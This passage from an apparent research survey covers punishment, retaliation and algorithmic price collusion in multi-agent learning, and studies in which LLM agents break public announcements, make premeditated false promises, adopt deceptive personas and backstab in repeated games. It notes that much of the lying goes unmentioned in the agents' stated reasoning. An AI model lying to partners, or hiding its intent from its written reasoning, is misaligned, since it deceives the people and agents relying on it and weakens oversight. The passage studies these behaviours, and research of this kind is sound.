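Since then, researchers have tried to get learning agents to use penalties effectively. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* that simply letting independent learners impose fines often fails to produce cooperation. A likely reason is that an agent loses reward as soon as it imposes a fine but benefits only after others have changed their behaviour. Independent learners fail to discover reciprocity for much the same reason.

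Tang and colleagues use a formula to decide when one agent should fine another. Each agent trains a neural network to predict what another agent would do if it wanted to reduce the first agent's reward as much as possible. An action counts as defection if the network gives it more than an equal share of the probability (20% when there are five possible actions). Actions with higher probabilities bring larger fines. The agent also checks whether its past fines reduced defection. If they had no effect in half of the earlier periods, it fines only half of the defections it sees.

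In one test, five agents each receive 1 point and can put it into a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. An agent that contributes gets 0.6 of its own point back, so it gains 0.4 by keeping the point instead. If each of the other four agents fines it more than 0.1 for keeping the point, contributing becomes the better choice. With fines of 0.3, the agents cooperated fully even when the punisher lost 1.4 points for each fine it imposed. With fines of 0.2, they cooperated fully only when the punisher lost 0.4 or less, because larger losses made it harder for the agents to learn.

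Fines were also proportionate. When agents could contribute part of their point, those that gave nothing received the full fine, those that gave 0.1 received 79% of it, and those that gave 0.2 received 70%.

The method depended on recognising defection. In the coin game that Foerster and colleagues also used, two agents with the full method earned a combined 24.6 points, but they earned almost nothing when an untrained network identified the defections. Reducing ineffective fines barely changed that total, because partners soon learned to avoid being fined. The reduction helped mainly against opponents that kept defecting regardless.

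This method doesn't explain why an agent would choose to pay to fine others. The formula determines when an agent issues a fine, so an agent can't learn to avoid the cost by leaving the fining to others. In Tang and colleagues' proof that agents learn to contribute, the cost of fining cancels out because agents pay it whether or not they contribute.

An opponent that plans ahead could also exploit the rule for stopping ineffective fines, because defecting through the first few fines makes later ones less likely. The games contain no messages. If they did, a network trained to detect harm might flag a harmful lie, but also an honest action that happened to hurt a competitor.

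### Language models and costly penalties

Language-model agents have used penalties less than people have. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a similar pooling game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens to contribute or keep. It also chose between two groups, only one of which allowed rewards and penalties. Each token spent on a penalty took three from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target one. People in an earlier experiment imposed 1.66 penalties for every reward, while the ratio among the models ranged from 0 to 0.88.

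Some models cooperated well anyway. Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the human average of 18.3, and imposed about 6 penalties for every 100 rewards. The low penalty rate is weak evidence that they were unwilling to punish, because none of their contributions was 5 tokens or less, so they had few obvious targets.

Enforcement failed more clearly with the reasoning model o1-mini. Its agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time and chose the group without penalties 72% of the time. One agent noted that nothing in that group could make others cooperate, so contributing nothing was the best way to increase its own payoff.

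Agents that do impose penalties may choose the wrong targets. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of a pooling game with the same price for penalties. In human experiments, the option to penalise others raised last-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. Among the Qwen agents, it lowered them by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens.

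At three of the six sizes, agents tended to penalise those that contributed most, while at the largest size they tended to penalise those that contributed least. The number of penalties an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the number it imposed in the next. The penalties were anonymous, so an agent could not direct its retaliation at the one that had penalised it.

These models are well behind current ones, so we cannot infer from either study how today's agents would use penalties. Neither study tested penalties for lying, because the agents could not talk to each other. Both studies do show, however, that giving agents the option to punish is not enough to make them cooperate.

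### When retaliation keeps prices high

Penalties can enforce a harmful rule as easily as a good one. *Normative Modules* (2024) treats punishment as a separate game, in which players judge whether each other's actions are cooperative and penalise those they consider uncooperative. According to the folk theorem, this game has infinitely many equilibria if it repeats forever. Agents can therefore use the same penalties to punish lying or to punish a cartel member for offering customers a discount.

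Sellers can sustain high prices through retaliation alone. Either of two sellers could gain in the short run by undercutting the other, but holds back if it expects a price war in response. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, describe several experiments in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high in this way without communicating. They also cite a study of petrol stations in Germany, which found higher margins in local markets where two competing stations had both adopted algorithmic pricing.

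Another of their examples is RealPage, which the US Department of Justice sued in August 2024, alleging that its software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases. Since those landlords used the same company's software, the case is less relevant to agents that learn separately.

Independent learners can collude on prices, but those in Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma learned to defect, probably because they learn differently. The pricing agents use Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action after each combination of prices in the previous round. Work that Sivachandran and Paleja cite shows that Q-learners can also learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

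In what game theorists call a simple penal code, players follow an agreed path, and if one of them departs from it, they all switch to a path that punishes that player. Examples include the grim trigger and a cartel that answers discounts with a price war.

### Measuring and removing retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja detect retaliation by comparing how an agent acts after its rival cooperates with how it acts after its rival defects. They measure the difference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Researchers could use the same measure to test whether agents lie in revenge. Suppose B sends a false report 5% of the time after A has been honest and 35% of the time after A has lied. The probability of a true report then falls from 95% to 65%, so the distance is (0.30 + 0.30)/2 = 0.30. It would be 0 for an agent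 that ignored A's conduct and 1 for one that strictly followed tit-for-tat.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that the distance is at least the average loss per round that punishment causes, divided by the range of possible rewards, so an effective threat always produces a distance above zero. In the running example, babbling reduces a liar's reward by 2 a round and rewards range from 0 to 5, so the distance must be at least 0.4.

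Their method, CURB, subtracts λ times this distance from the agent's reward during training, so λ sets how much the agent loses by retaliating. If λ is large enough, no simple penal code that relies on punishment can be a stable result of training. The proof covers only two players.

Removing the threat of punishment might not lower prices, because both sellers could settle on a high price and keep it whatever the other did. CURB therefore also trains each agent on invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't retaliate. The researchers added five of these for every hundred steps. These experiences are false as long as the rival would retaliate, so CURB works partly by misleading the agents about each other.

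Sivachandran and Paleja scored collusion from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (monopoly profits). Without any intervention, two Q-learners scored 0.88. CURB with λ = 0.2 reduced this to 0.003. The penalty alone removed only some of the collusion, and the invented experiences alone had little effect. Three sellers needed a stronger penalty (λ = 0.5). The method also worked when sellers set quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion among agents that used neural networks.

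### What would happen to useful retaliation

CURB could also remove the retaliation that keeps agents honest. In the running example, B deters A from lying by treating A differently after a lie, whether by fining A, ignoring A or lying back. If CURB counted lies as defection, B would lose reward for treating A differently, and once B stopped doing so, the agents would end up babbling. Nobody would benefit from this loss of trust between honest agents, whereas customers benefit when a price cartel is broken up.

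Designers can try to avoid this by how they define defection. In the pricing experiments, an agent counted as defecting if its price was below the median of recent prices. With that definition, CURB would penalise retaliation against price cuts and could leave retaliation against lies unpenalised. Sivachandran and Paleja consider this selectivity an advantage because it lets a designer target only the cooperation that harms others. But they did not test it in a game where agents had both a harmful agreement and a useful one to protect.

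The two kinds of retaliation may be hard to separate. A seller might punish a lie by cutting its price, and the other seller's next price cut could be either retaliation or ordinary competition. Honesty can also be part of the harmful agreement. If two sellers tell each other their planned prices and punish false announcements, the retaliation that keeps them truthful also helps keep prices high.

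## How honesty changes over repeated rounds

Retaliation can keep agents honest only if they act differently after seeing a lie. To see whether they do, Shi and colleagues had groups of five language-model agents play ten-round games in which every announcement and action became public at the end of each round. The agents used GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In 18 settings all five agents used the same model, and in 108 settings the group mixed two models. Each setting ran 20 times, which produced about 126,000 observations, each recording one agent in one round.

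In each round, the agents write private plans, make public announcements in turn, and then choose their actions in private. Each agent then gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 and writes a short comment, such as that another diner announced a cheap dish but ordered an expensive one. These notes go into the prompt for the agent's next plan.

The six games differ in whether a false announcement can help the agent that makes it.

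| Game | Rules for five agents | Could a false announcement help its sender, if believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Each orders a cheap or an expensive dish, and they split the bill equally | Yes, if it persuades others to order cheaply |
| Public Goods | Each puts 0 to 5 tokens into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally | Yes, if it persuades others to contribute |
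| Tragedy of the Commons | Each catches 0 to 5 fish, but nobody gets any if the total exceeds 15 | Rarely, since others who expect a small catch may take more themselves |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteers get 0, and the others get 1 if anyone volunteers or −5 if nobody does | No, since others who expect a volunteer won't come forward |
| El Farol Bar | Staying home pays 0, and going pays 10 if at most two agents go or −5 otherwise | No, since others who expect an empty bar will go |
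| Weakest Link | Each chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets three times the lowest effort minus twice its own | No, since all do best by choosing the same high effort |

### Planned and unplanned breaks

A broken announcement counts as premeditated if the agent's plan already differed from it. In the settings with one model, agents broke about 49% of their announcements on average, and about 79% of those breaks were premeditated.

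No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in the Weakest Link and broke 62% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama-4-Maverick broke 10% in the Tragedy of the Commons and 99% in El Farol. In four settings, agents had planned fewer than half of their breaks, with a low of 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. All four were in games where a false announcement rarely or never helps. The agents in these settings probably announced what they planned to do, then changed their choice after hearing the others.

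A plan that describes a lie may not show what caused the lie. The planning prompt asks the agent what it will do and, separately, what it will announce, which may suggest to the agent that the two can differ. Later prompts include the agent's plan, so it may carry out the lie partly because it has just read the plan. Researchers could test this by altering the plans and seeing whether the actions change.

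Agents say much less about breaking a promise when nobody asks about it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in single-round versions of the same games. They told each agent what it had supposedly announced, instead of letting it choose, and then asked for its action. The models broke 56.6% of these announcements, but most models' written reasoning usually didn't acknowledge the break.

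*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* reports something similar for agents with a deceptive persona in the prisoner's dilemma. A classifier trained on the text of their private reasoning could not tell promises they meant to keep from promises they meant to break. A second classifier, trained on the model's internal activations, separated them perfectly. But those activations were taken just as the model was stating its move, so the classifier may have detected the choice to defect rather than an intention to deceive. The test of the written reasoning was also weak, because the agents meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises in the comparison.

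### From the first round to the tenth

Shi and colleagues distinguish four patterns. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke in selected rounds.

| Pattern | Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable deception | GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90 | 97 | 100 | 92 |
| | Llama, El Farol | 100 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| | Llama, Public Goods | 89 | 87 | 87 | 90 |
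| Rapid learning toward honesty | Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100 | 6 | 22 | 21 |
| | Claude, Public Goods | 100 | 17 | 6 | 8 |
| | GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97 | 62 | 11 | 5 |
| Gradual decline | Claude, Tragedy of the Commons | 95 | 76 | 48 | 41 |
| | Llama, Weakest Link | 72 | 52 | 12 | 10 |
| | GPT-5.2, Weakest Link | 57 | 19 | 15 | 11 |
| Rising deception | GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10 | 19 | 36 | 33 |

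The labels are approximate, because GPT-5.2 improved faster in the Weakest Link, which is classified as a gradual decline, than in Public Goods, which is classified as rapid learning.

Averaged over all 18 settings, the share of broken announcements fell from 70% in the first round to 50% in the second and 44% in the tenth. About three-quarters of the drop came between the first and second rounds. Agents were least honest in the first round, before they had seen anyone lie, so those lies can't have been retaliation. The prompts also never tell the agents that more rounds will follow, so at first they have no reason to protect a reputation. After one round, they have seen their partners' lies and can infer that the game repeats, and either could explain the sudden change.

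In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, about 98% of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer and then did not. Nobody volunteered in any of the 20 groups, so every agent lost 5. In the second round, their average payoff rose to 0.07.

GPT-5.2 in the same game is the only case that Shi and colleagues classify as rising deception. It is a poor example because the agents had planned so few of the breaks. Shi and colleagues think GPT-5.2 learned to leave volunteering to others. If so, it didn't benefit. Its average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the tenth, which implies that nobody volunteered in roughly a third of the groups.

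### Honest agents that do not cooperate

Honesty and cooperation can change independently. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent that switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill. It pays only 1.2 of the increase, so it gains 3.8, while each of the others loses 1.2. Each agent earns 3.00 if all five order the cheap dish, but only 2.00 if they all order the expensive one.

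GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke nearly all their announcements in this game (96.7% and 98.4%), but the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00 and the Llama agents 2.99. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. The Llama agents did the reverse, so they cooperated almost perfectly.

The Llama agents' messages were false but probably not deceptive, because believing them would give a diner no extra reason to order cheaply. The agents still gave each other an average trust score of only 1.07 out of 5. These scores reflect whether agents do what they announce, which is narrower than whether others are willing to rely on them.

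Claude agents became much more honest in the Diner's Dilemma, but they kept ordering the expensive dish and earning 2.00. In Public Goods, we can calculate a group's average contribution from its average payoff, which is 5 plus half the average contribution.

| Public Goods, five copies of one model | Announcements broken, rounds 1 and 10 | Average contribution out of 5 tokens, rounds 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
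| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% and 8% | 0.0 and 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% and 5% | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 89% and 90% | 2.0 and 0.4 |

Only the Claude agents became both more honest and more cooperative. The GPT-5.2 agents briefly raised their contributions to about 1 token in the second round, then learned to announce truthfully that they would give almost nothing. Cooperation broke down among the Llama agents, although their rate of false announcements hardly changed.

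### Groups that mix models

A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round in the Diner's Dilemma, while each of the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 a round and they earned 2.62 each. These payoffs are consistent with the majority always ordering the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

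Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models treat announcements. Llama seems to take a promise of cheap orders as a commitment and to order cheaply in return, whereas the other two treat announcements as non-binding. When the Llama agent announced last instead of first, its payoff fell to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude, even though it had heard everyone else's announcements.

A fixed habit of ignoring announcements can't explain one result. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents earned 1.53, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agents ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time. They were far more selfish when grouped with a lone Llama agent.

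A payoff gap also doesn't always mean one agent exploited another. The largest gap was in El Farol, where a lone Claude agent earned 8.51 more than each of four Llama agents, though Shi and colleagues describe the differences in that game as minimal. Llama agents playing together almost always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, earning nothing. A Claude agent that goes to the empty bar earns 10 without reducing their payoffs.

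In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude and GPT-5.2 each earned about 2.00. According to Shi and colleagues, both lied in the first round and were announcing their expensive orders truthfully by the fourth. An agent that followed this pattern would have lied in at most 30% of the ten rounds. With one GPT-5.2 agent among four Claude agents, the deception rates were within that limit, at 21% and 10%. With one Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents, the rates were 44% for Claude and 66% for GPT-5.2, so the agents in those groups must have gone on lying for longer.

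Newer models can also earn less when they play with different models. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested five different models together in a game where the group can collect more apples only if agents clean up. Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most, which is evidence of free-riding rather than lying.

Changing partners makes cooperation harder still. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) matched six models with each other in four games without a message stage, and scored payoffs from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Agents averaged 0.59 when they kept the same partners and 0.32 when partners changed every round, even though they could see each new partner's recent record. When they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners, the average was 0.23, but the margins of error overlap,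 so the extra information may have made no difference.

### False promises in a noisy game

An agent that sees a partner defect may not know whether the defection was intentional. The experiments in *Multi-Level Analysis* create this doubt by reversing 10% of actions in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. All the agents ran on Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, and differed only in their persona. The neutral persona had no special motive. The benevolent persona cared about its partner's payoff as much as its own and didn't wish to deceive, but would defend itself. The deceptive persona cared more about its own payoff and was allowed, but not ordered, to mislead.

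In this game, each agent scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and its partner scores 0. With 10% of actions reversed, two agents that always meant to cooperate would average 2.89 a round, and two that always meant to defect would average 1.29. The table shows what each persona scored.

| | With a neutral partner | With a benevolent partner | With a deceptive partner |
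|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent | 2.33 | 1.84 | 1.55 |
| Benevolent agent | 2.34 | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| Deceptive agent | 1.69 | 1.63 | 1.45 |

The deceptive agents earned less than the others with every kind of partner. Their messages were almost useless for predicting their next action, and their games mostly turned into mutual defection. The paper attributes this to the loss of trust after false promises. But the deceptive agents defected nearly all the time even when they couldn't send messages, so their partners may have been retaliating against the defections rather than the false promises.

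After mutual defection in other pairs, honest messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation from 9% to 22%. However, the benevolent agents meant to cooperate in only about a third of rounds, although they kept every promise to do so. Like GPT-5.2 in Public Goods, they were honest but often defected.

Lying was much more profitable in a four-player game where each agent either harvests apples or cleans up the waste that stops apples from growing. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds when it harvested.

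The other three could see who was harvesting but couldn't keep that agent away from the apples. If they stopped cleaning, they would lose their own harvest too. Unlike agents in the two-player game, they couldn't stop cooperating with a liar without harming others. On average, agents in the four-player game cleaned more when they could exchange messages.

Communication increases cooperation more in some models than in others. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), it raised average cooperation from 59% to 92%, and Grok agents' cooperation from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen agents reached only 62% with the fullest communication. They also lied while defecting, with deception rates between 20% and 34%.

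### Bluffs, diversions and backstabs

Bhandary and colleagues studied lying in a more hostile setting. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini managed industry, armed forces and a shared biosphere for up to 40 turns. An agent could attack its neighbours and seize their industry, but everyone would lose if the biosphere ran out. The researchers also falsely told the agents that green energy could restore the biosphere.

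In most versions, agents declare whether they will attack on the next turn and, if so, whom. About 18,700 declarations fall into five types when compared with what the agents then did.

| Type | Declaration | Action | Share without permission to lie | Share with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest peace or honest threat | No attack, or an attack on a named agent | As declared | 56% | 35% |
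| Bluff | An attack | No attack | About 26% | About 30% |
| Diversion | An attack on one agent | An attack on another | 17% | 34% |
| Backstab | No attack | An attack | 0.4% to 2% across conditions | 0.4% to 2% across conditions |

Without permission to lie, agents made declarations that turned out false 44% of the time, but many of these may have been changes of mind. The agents did not record private plans, and a target can become stronger or drop out before the attack. The increase to 65% with permission is better evidence of deliberate lying, because permission should have little effect on how often an agent honestly changes its mind. Most of that increase came from diversions.

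Giving agents records of their neighbours' truthfulness left the overall rate of lying almost unchanged but made backstabs rarer. The records also seemed to help the group survive. The biosphere ran out in 13% of runs without them and in none with them.

Declarations had mixed effects. The biosphere ran out in 7% of runs with declarations, compared with 40% of runs without them. But the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and the number of attacks rose slightly.

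Knowing how much of the biosphere remained didn't make agents more careful, although the paper's summary says it reduced depletion. In runs that started with a large stock, informed agents preserved 57% of it and uninformed agents 73%. The rate of lying stayed between 65% and 70%, though informed agents made more empty threats and fewer diversions.

Bhandary and colleagues suggest that backstabs could have been so rare because agents feared retaliation, perhaps having learned this fear from text about game theory during pre-training. They didn't test this. A direct test would compare agents whose victims can retaliate with agents whose victims can't. It would also help to know how often agents promised peace, because backstabs could be rare simply because agents seldom made that promise. If only 4% of declarations promised peace, for example, a backstab rate of 2% would mean that agents broke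 half of those promises.

### What caused the breakdown

Seeing a record of past lies is not enough to make agents honest. Bhandary and colleagues found that agents with records of their neighbours' truthfulness lied about as often as agents without them. Shi and colleagues showed every group the results of each round, so they cannot tell whether seeing lies caused the later improvement. To test this, they would need to hide the announcements or the actions from some groups.

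The evidence that payoffs matter is stronger. Each of Shi and colleagues' models was far more honest in some games than in others. In *Multi-Level Analysis*, the deceptive persona did worse than the others in pairs but did well in a group that couldn't exclude it. Instructions matter too. Adding a sentence that permitted lies raised the rate of false declarations by about half.

Cooperation also failed at different times. In many of Shi and colleagues' settings, agents broke their promises from the first round, so there was little cooperation from the start. The main exception was Llama in the Public Goods game, where contributions fell steadily. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, cooperation could start well and collapse later, even between two neutral agents.

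### Learning that ends with the conversation

The agents in these three studies could adjust only because their prompts contained a record of earlier rounds, since their parameters didn't change during play. Shi and colleagues started each run with an empty record, and the agents' honesty returned to its starting level. In Public Goods, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round of every new run but had almost stopped breaking them by the tenth.

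Training changes a model's parameters, so its effects carry over to new conversations. It can also move behavior in the opposite direction. For example, when Piche and colleagues trained models with independent learning, the models came to play greedily. We therefore can't infer from a rise in honesty over ten rounds what the same model would do after training on thousands of such games.

A population of agents can also change even if no individual agent learns. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually switch to the models that earn the most. When agents kept the same partners, this switching raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.99. Selection favoured cooperative models because they did well with each other, but only when they met the same partners repeatedly. Without repetition, the average score started at 0.07 and selection reduced it to 0.02.

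## How trust returns after a breach

In the running example, babbling after a lie lowers each agent's payoff by 2 a round, so both would gain by repairing the relationship. For that to happen, the liar has to show that it has changed, the victim has to be willing to test this, and the punishment has to end.

A promise to be honest shows very little, because a liar that plans to lie again would make the same promise. Amends, such as knowingly acting on a false report, are more useful. If A alternated between lying and making amends, it would average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 it would earn by being honest. Amends therefore leave a patient agent with no reason to lie again, though they don't prove that A has reformed.

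B risks little by testing A. If B acts on one report and A is still lying, B earns 0 instead of 1. If A has become honest for good, B gains 2 in every round from then on, which is worth 20 when the discount factor δ is 0.9. The test is worthwhile if B thinks there is at least a 1 in 21 chance that A has reformed. But the sooner B tests A, the less A loses by lying. At this discount factor, babbling must last at least two rounds to deter a lie, so B should wait until the third, even though both agents would gain by renegotiating and skipping the wait.

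### What each rule does after a lie and after a misreading

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) describes three ways to keep errors from ruining cooperation. An agent can be generous and let some offences go unpunished. It can be contrite and accept punishment for its own offences. Or it can follow a rule called Pavlov, which switches actions whenever the last payoff was low.

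The table compares five rules in two cases of the running example. Both agents follow the same rule and act on everything they hear, unless they are babbling. In the first case, A tells one lie in round 1 and then follows the rule. In the second, A's report is true, but B misreads it, earns 0 and concludes that A lied.

| Rule | Rounds 2, 3 and 4 after a real lie | Rounds 2, 3 and 4 after a misreading |
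|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger: babble forever after one lie | Babbling, for good | Babbling, for good |
| Strict tit-for-tat: copy the partner's last move | B lies, A lies, B lies, and so on | B lies, A lies, B lies, and so on |
| Tit-for-two-tats: lie only after two lies in a row | Both honest | Both honest |
| Contrite tit-for-tat: lie only in answer to a lie one did not provoke | B lies, then both honest | B lies, A lies, B lies, and so on |
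| Pavlov: switch after earning 0 or 2 | Both lie, then both honest | B lies, both lie, then both honest |

Contrition works well after A lies to B. A knows that it provoked B's false report, so it doesn't answer with another, and B's single retaliation is enough to deter a patient agent from lying. Contrition also helps after an honest mistake that A has noticed. It fails when B misreads A's report as a lie, because A doesn't know about the misreading and treats B's retaliation as an unprovoked lie.

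Pavlov recovers in both cases, but it punishes too lightly, because A gains 2 by lying and loses only 1 in the round when both lie. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't punish a single lie.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random. It answers a lie with the truth with probability g, and otherwise lies back. As long as A keeps acting on B's reports, a lie brings A 2 at once and costs it 3δ(1 − g) on average a round later. The threat therefore deters lying if

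g ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ).

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, B can forgive about a quarter of all lies, but if δ is 2/3, B can't forgive any. Suppose g is 0.25 and each agent misreads one report in a hundred, with the same error rate for true and false reports. In the long run, about 3% of reports are then false, and the agents' average payoff is 2.97 a round, compared with 2.5 under strict tit-for-tat.

Experiments with people support the same conclusion. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that accidental slights reduced cooperation when the partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and they recommend generosity to counter this. Klapwijk and Van Lange, in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, argue that generosity helps because it communicates trust to the other person. Another option is to work out whether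 an offence was deliberate before responding to it. Au and Nau, in *Accident or Intention*, developed a technique that does this by looking for anomalies in the other player's behaviour.

### Language models after one defection

Early language models differed greatly in how readily they forgave. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated afterwards. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, and changing the wording, labels and currency made little difference. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that the older Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when an opponent defected less than 30% of the time, whereas Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate.

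GPT-4's behaviour may have been opportunism rather than a grudge. Against a program that always cooperates after the first round, defecting earns 10 a round and cooperating earns 8. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 what the program would do, it defected from the start. But it began to cooperate again when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

Later models vary too. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the outcome of one round of a prisoner's dilemma to each model and asked for its next move, 50 times per outcome. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got 0. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The last column of the table is calculated from these rates, assuming that each model's move depends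 only on the previous round.

| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting its partner | Cooperates after mutual defection | Rounds until two copies both cooperate again after one defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | About 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Never |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | Nearly always | About 3 |
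| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | About 4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 followed a rule called Forgiver, which retaliates for one round and then cooperates. After a breach, two copies following this rule would take turns exploiting each other forever, as under strict tit-for-tat. Two copies of GPT-5 escape this cycle because a copy that has exploited its partner sometimes keeps defecting, which leads to mutual defection, and then both cooperate.

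Forgiveness also depended on the instructions. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defected almost every time. When they asked the models to keep the other agent's welfare in mind, all five followed rules similar to Forgiver.

### Apologies and amends

Agents that can send messages can apologise after a breach. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether apologies predict better behaviour. They told two copies of a model how a round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had sent, and chose its next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers rounds in which the agent had exploited its partner, leaving itself with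 no penalty points and its partner with 10.

| Model | Words only: offender cooperates after apologising | Words only: partner cooperates | Offenders that paid when they could | Both cooperate after a paid apology | Both cooperate after an unpaid apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 | Only one case |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
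| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | No cases |

Gemini's results show that an offender can apologize sincerely and still fail to regain its partner's trust. Offenders cooperated after every apology they made without a payment, but their partners defected in 18 of those 22 cases. All eight partners that received a payment cooperated. The payments averaged 5 points, which split the penalty evenly.

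Claude's results show the opposite, so payment is not a reliable sign of reform in every model. Some Claude agents may have confused the two options, since a few described mutual defection as cooperation. The agents also chose whether to pay, so those that paid may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. To find out whether payment itself restores trust, Ufeoshi and colleagues would have to assign payments at random. The experiment also ended after one further move, too soon to tell whether any repair lasted.

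A deceptive agent can apologise as easily as an honest one. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, two neutral agents defected in rounds 16 and 17 of a noisy prisoner's dilemma. One sent a message expressing hope that they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. When neutral agents could exchange messages, they generally moved from harsh versions of tit-for-tat to forgiving ones. Deceptive agents used the same kind of reassurance to excuse further defections.

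The retaliation test in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* also included an "apology", made through a production choice because the agents could not send messages. Two agents running on Gemini Pro each chose how much to produce, and each earned its own quantity × (15 − total quantity). The profits below are calculated from this formula. After the agents had settled on cooperation, the researchers took over one agent's choices, first to betray its partner and then to make a conciliatory move.

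| | Quantity of the betrayed agent | Quantity of the offender | Profit of the betrayed agent | Profit of the offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Betrayal and retaliation | 5.0 | 5.625 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| Conciliation and return to cooperation | 3.75 | 2.5 | 32.8 | 21.9 |

The conciliatory move was a form of amends, because the offender earned 6.3 less than it would have under cooperation, and the betrayed agent earned 4.7 more. The betrayed agent also showed restraint by going back to producing 3.75, when it could have earned 39.1 by producing 6.25 against the offender's 2.5.

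This is still weak evidence that language models forgive. The paper shows a single sequence and doesn't say how many times the researchers ran the test. It matches each of the agent's responses to the offender's move in the same round, although the agents were supposed to choose simultaneously. Two selfish agents would also produce 5.0 each, so the agent may have stopped cooperating without intending to punish. In the paper's other game, the prompt included instructions to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. If the researchers gave similar advice here, the agent was partly following instructions.

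### Paying to check a partner

The most detailed study of how trust recovers, *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), measures trust by how much agents spend on checking. Four agents play an escape game in which each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if an agent volunteers the correct four-part password. Agents can see who has endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answer itself. An agent can spend one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteers it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

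Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth, called D, follows a script that sets when it gives a wrong answer. Agents normally remember earlier games. To separate trust from general caution, Chen also ran each model without memory, so every game was its first. Trust is how far an agent's checking falls below this baseline once it knows its partner's record.

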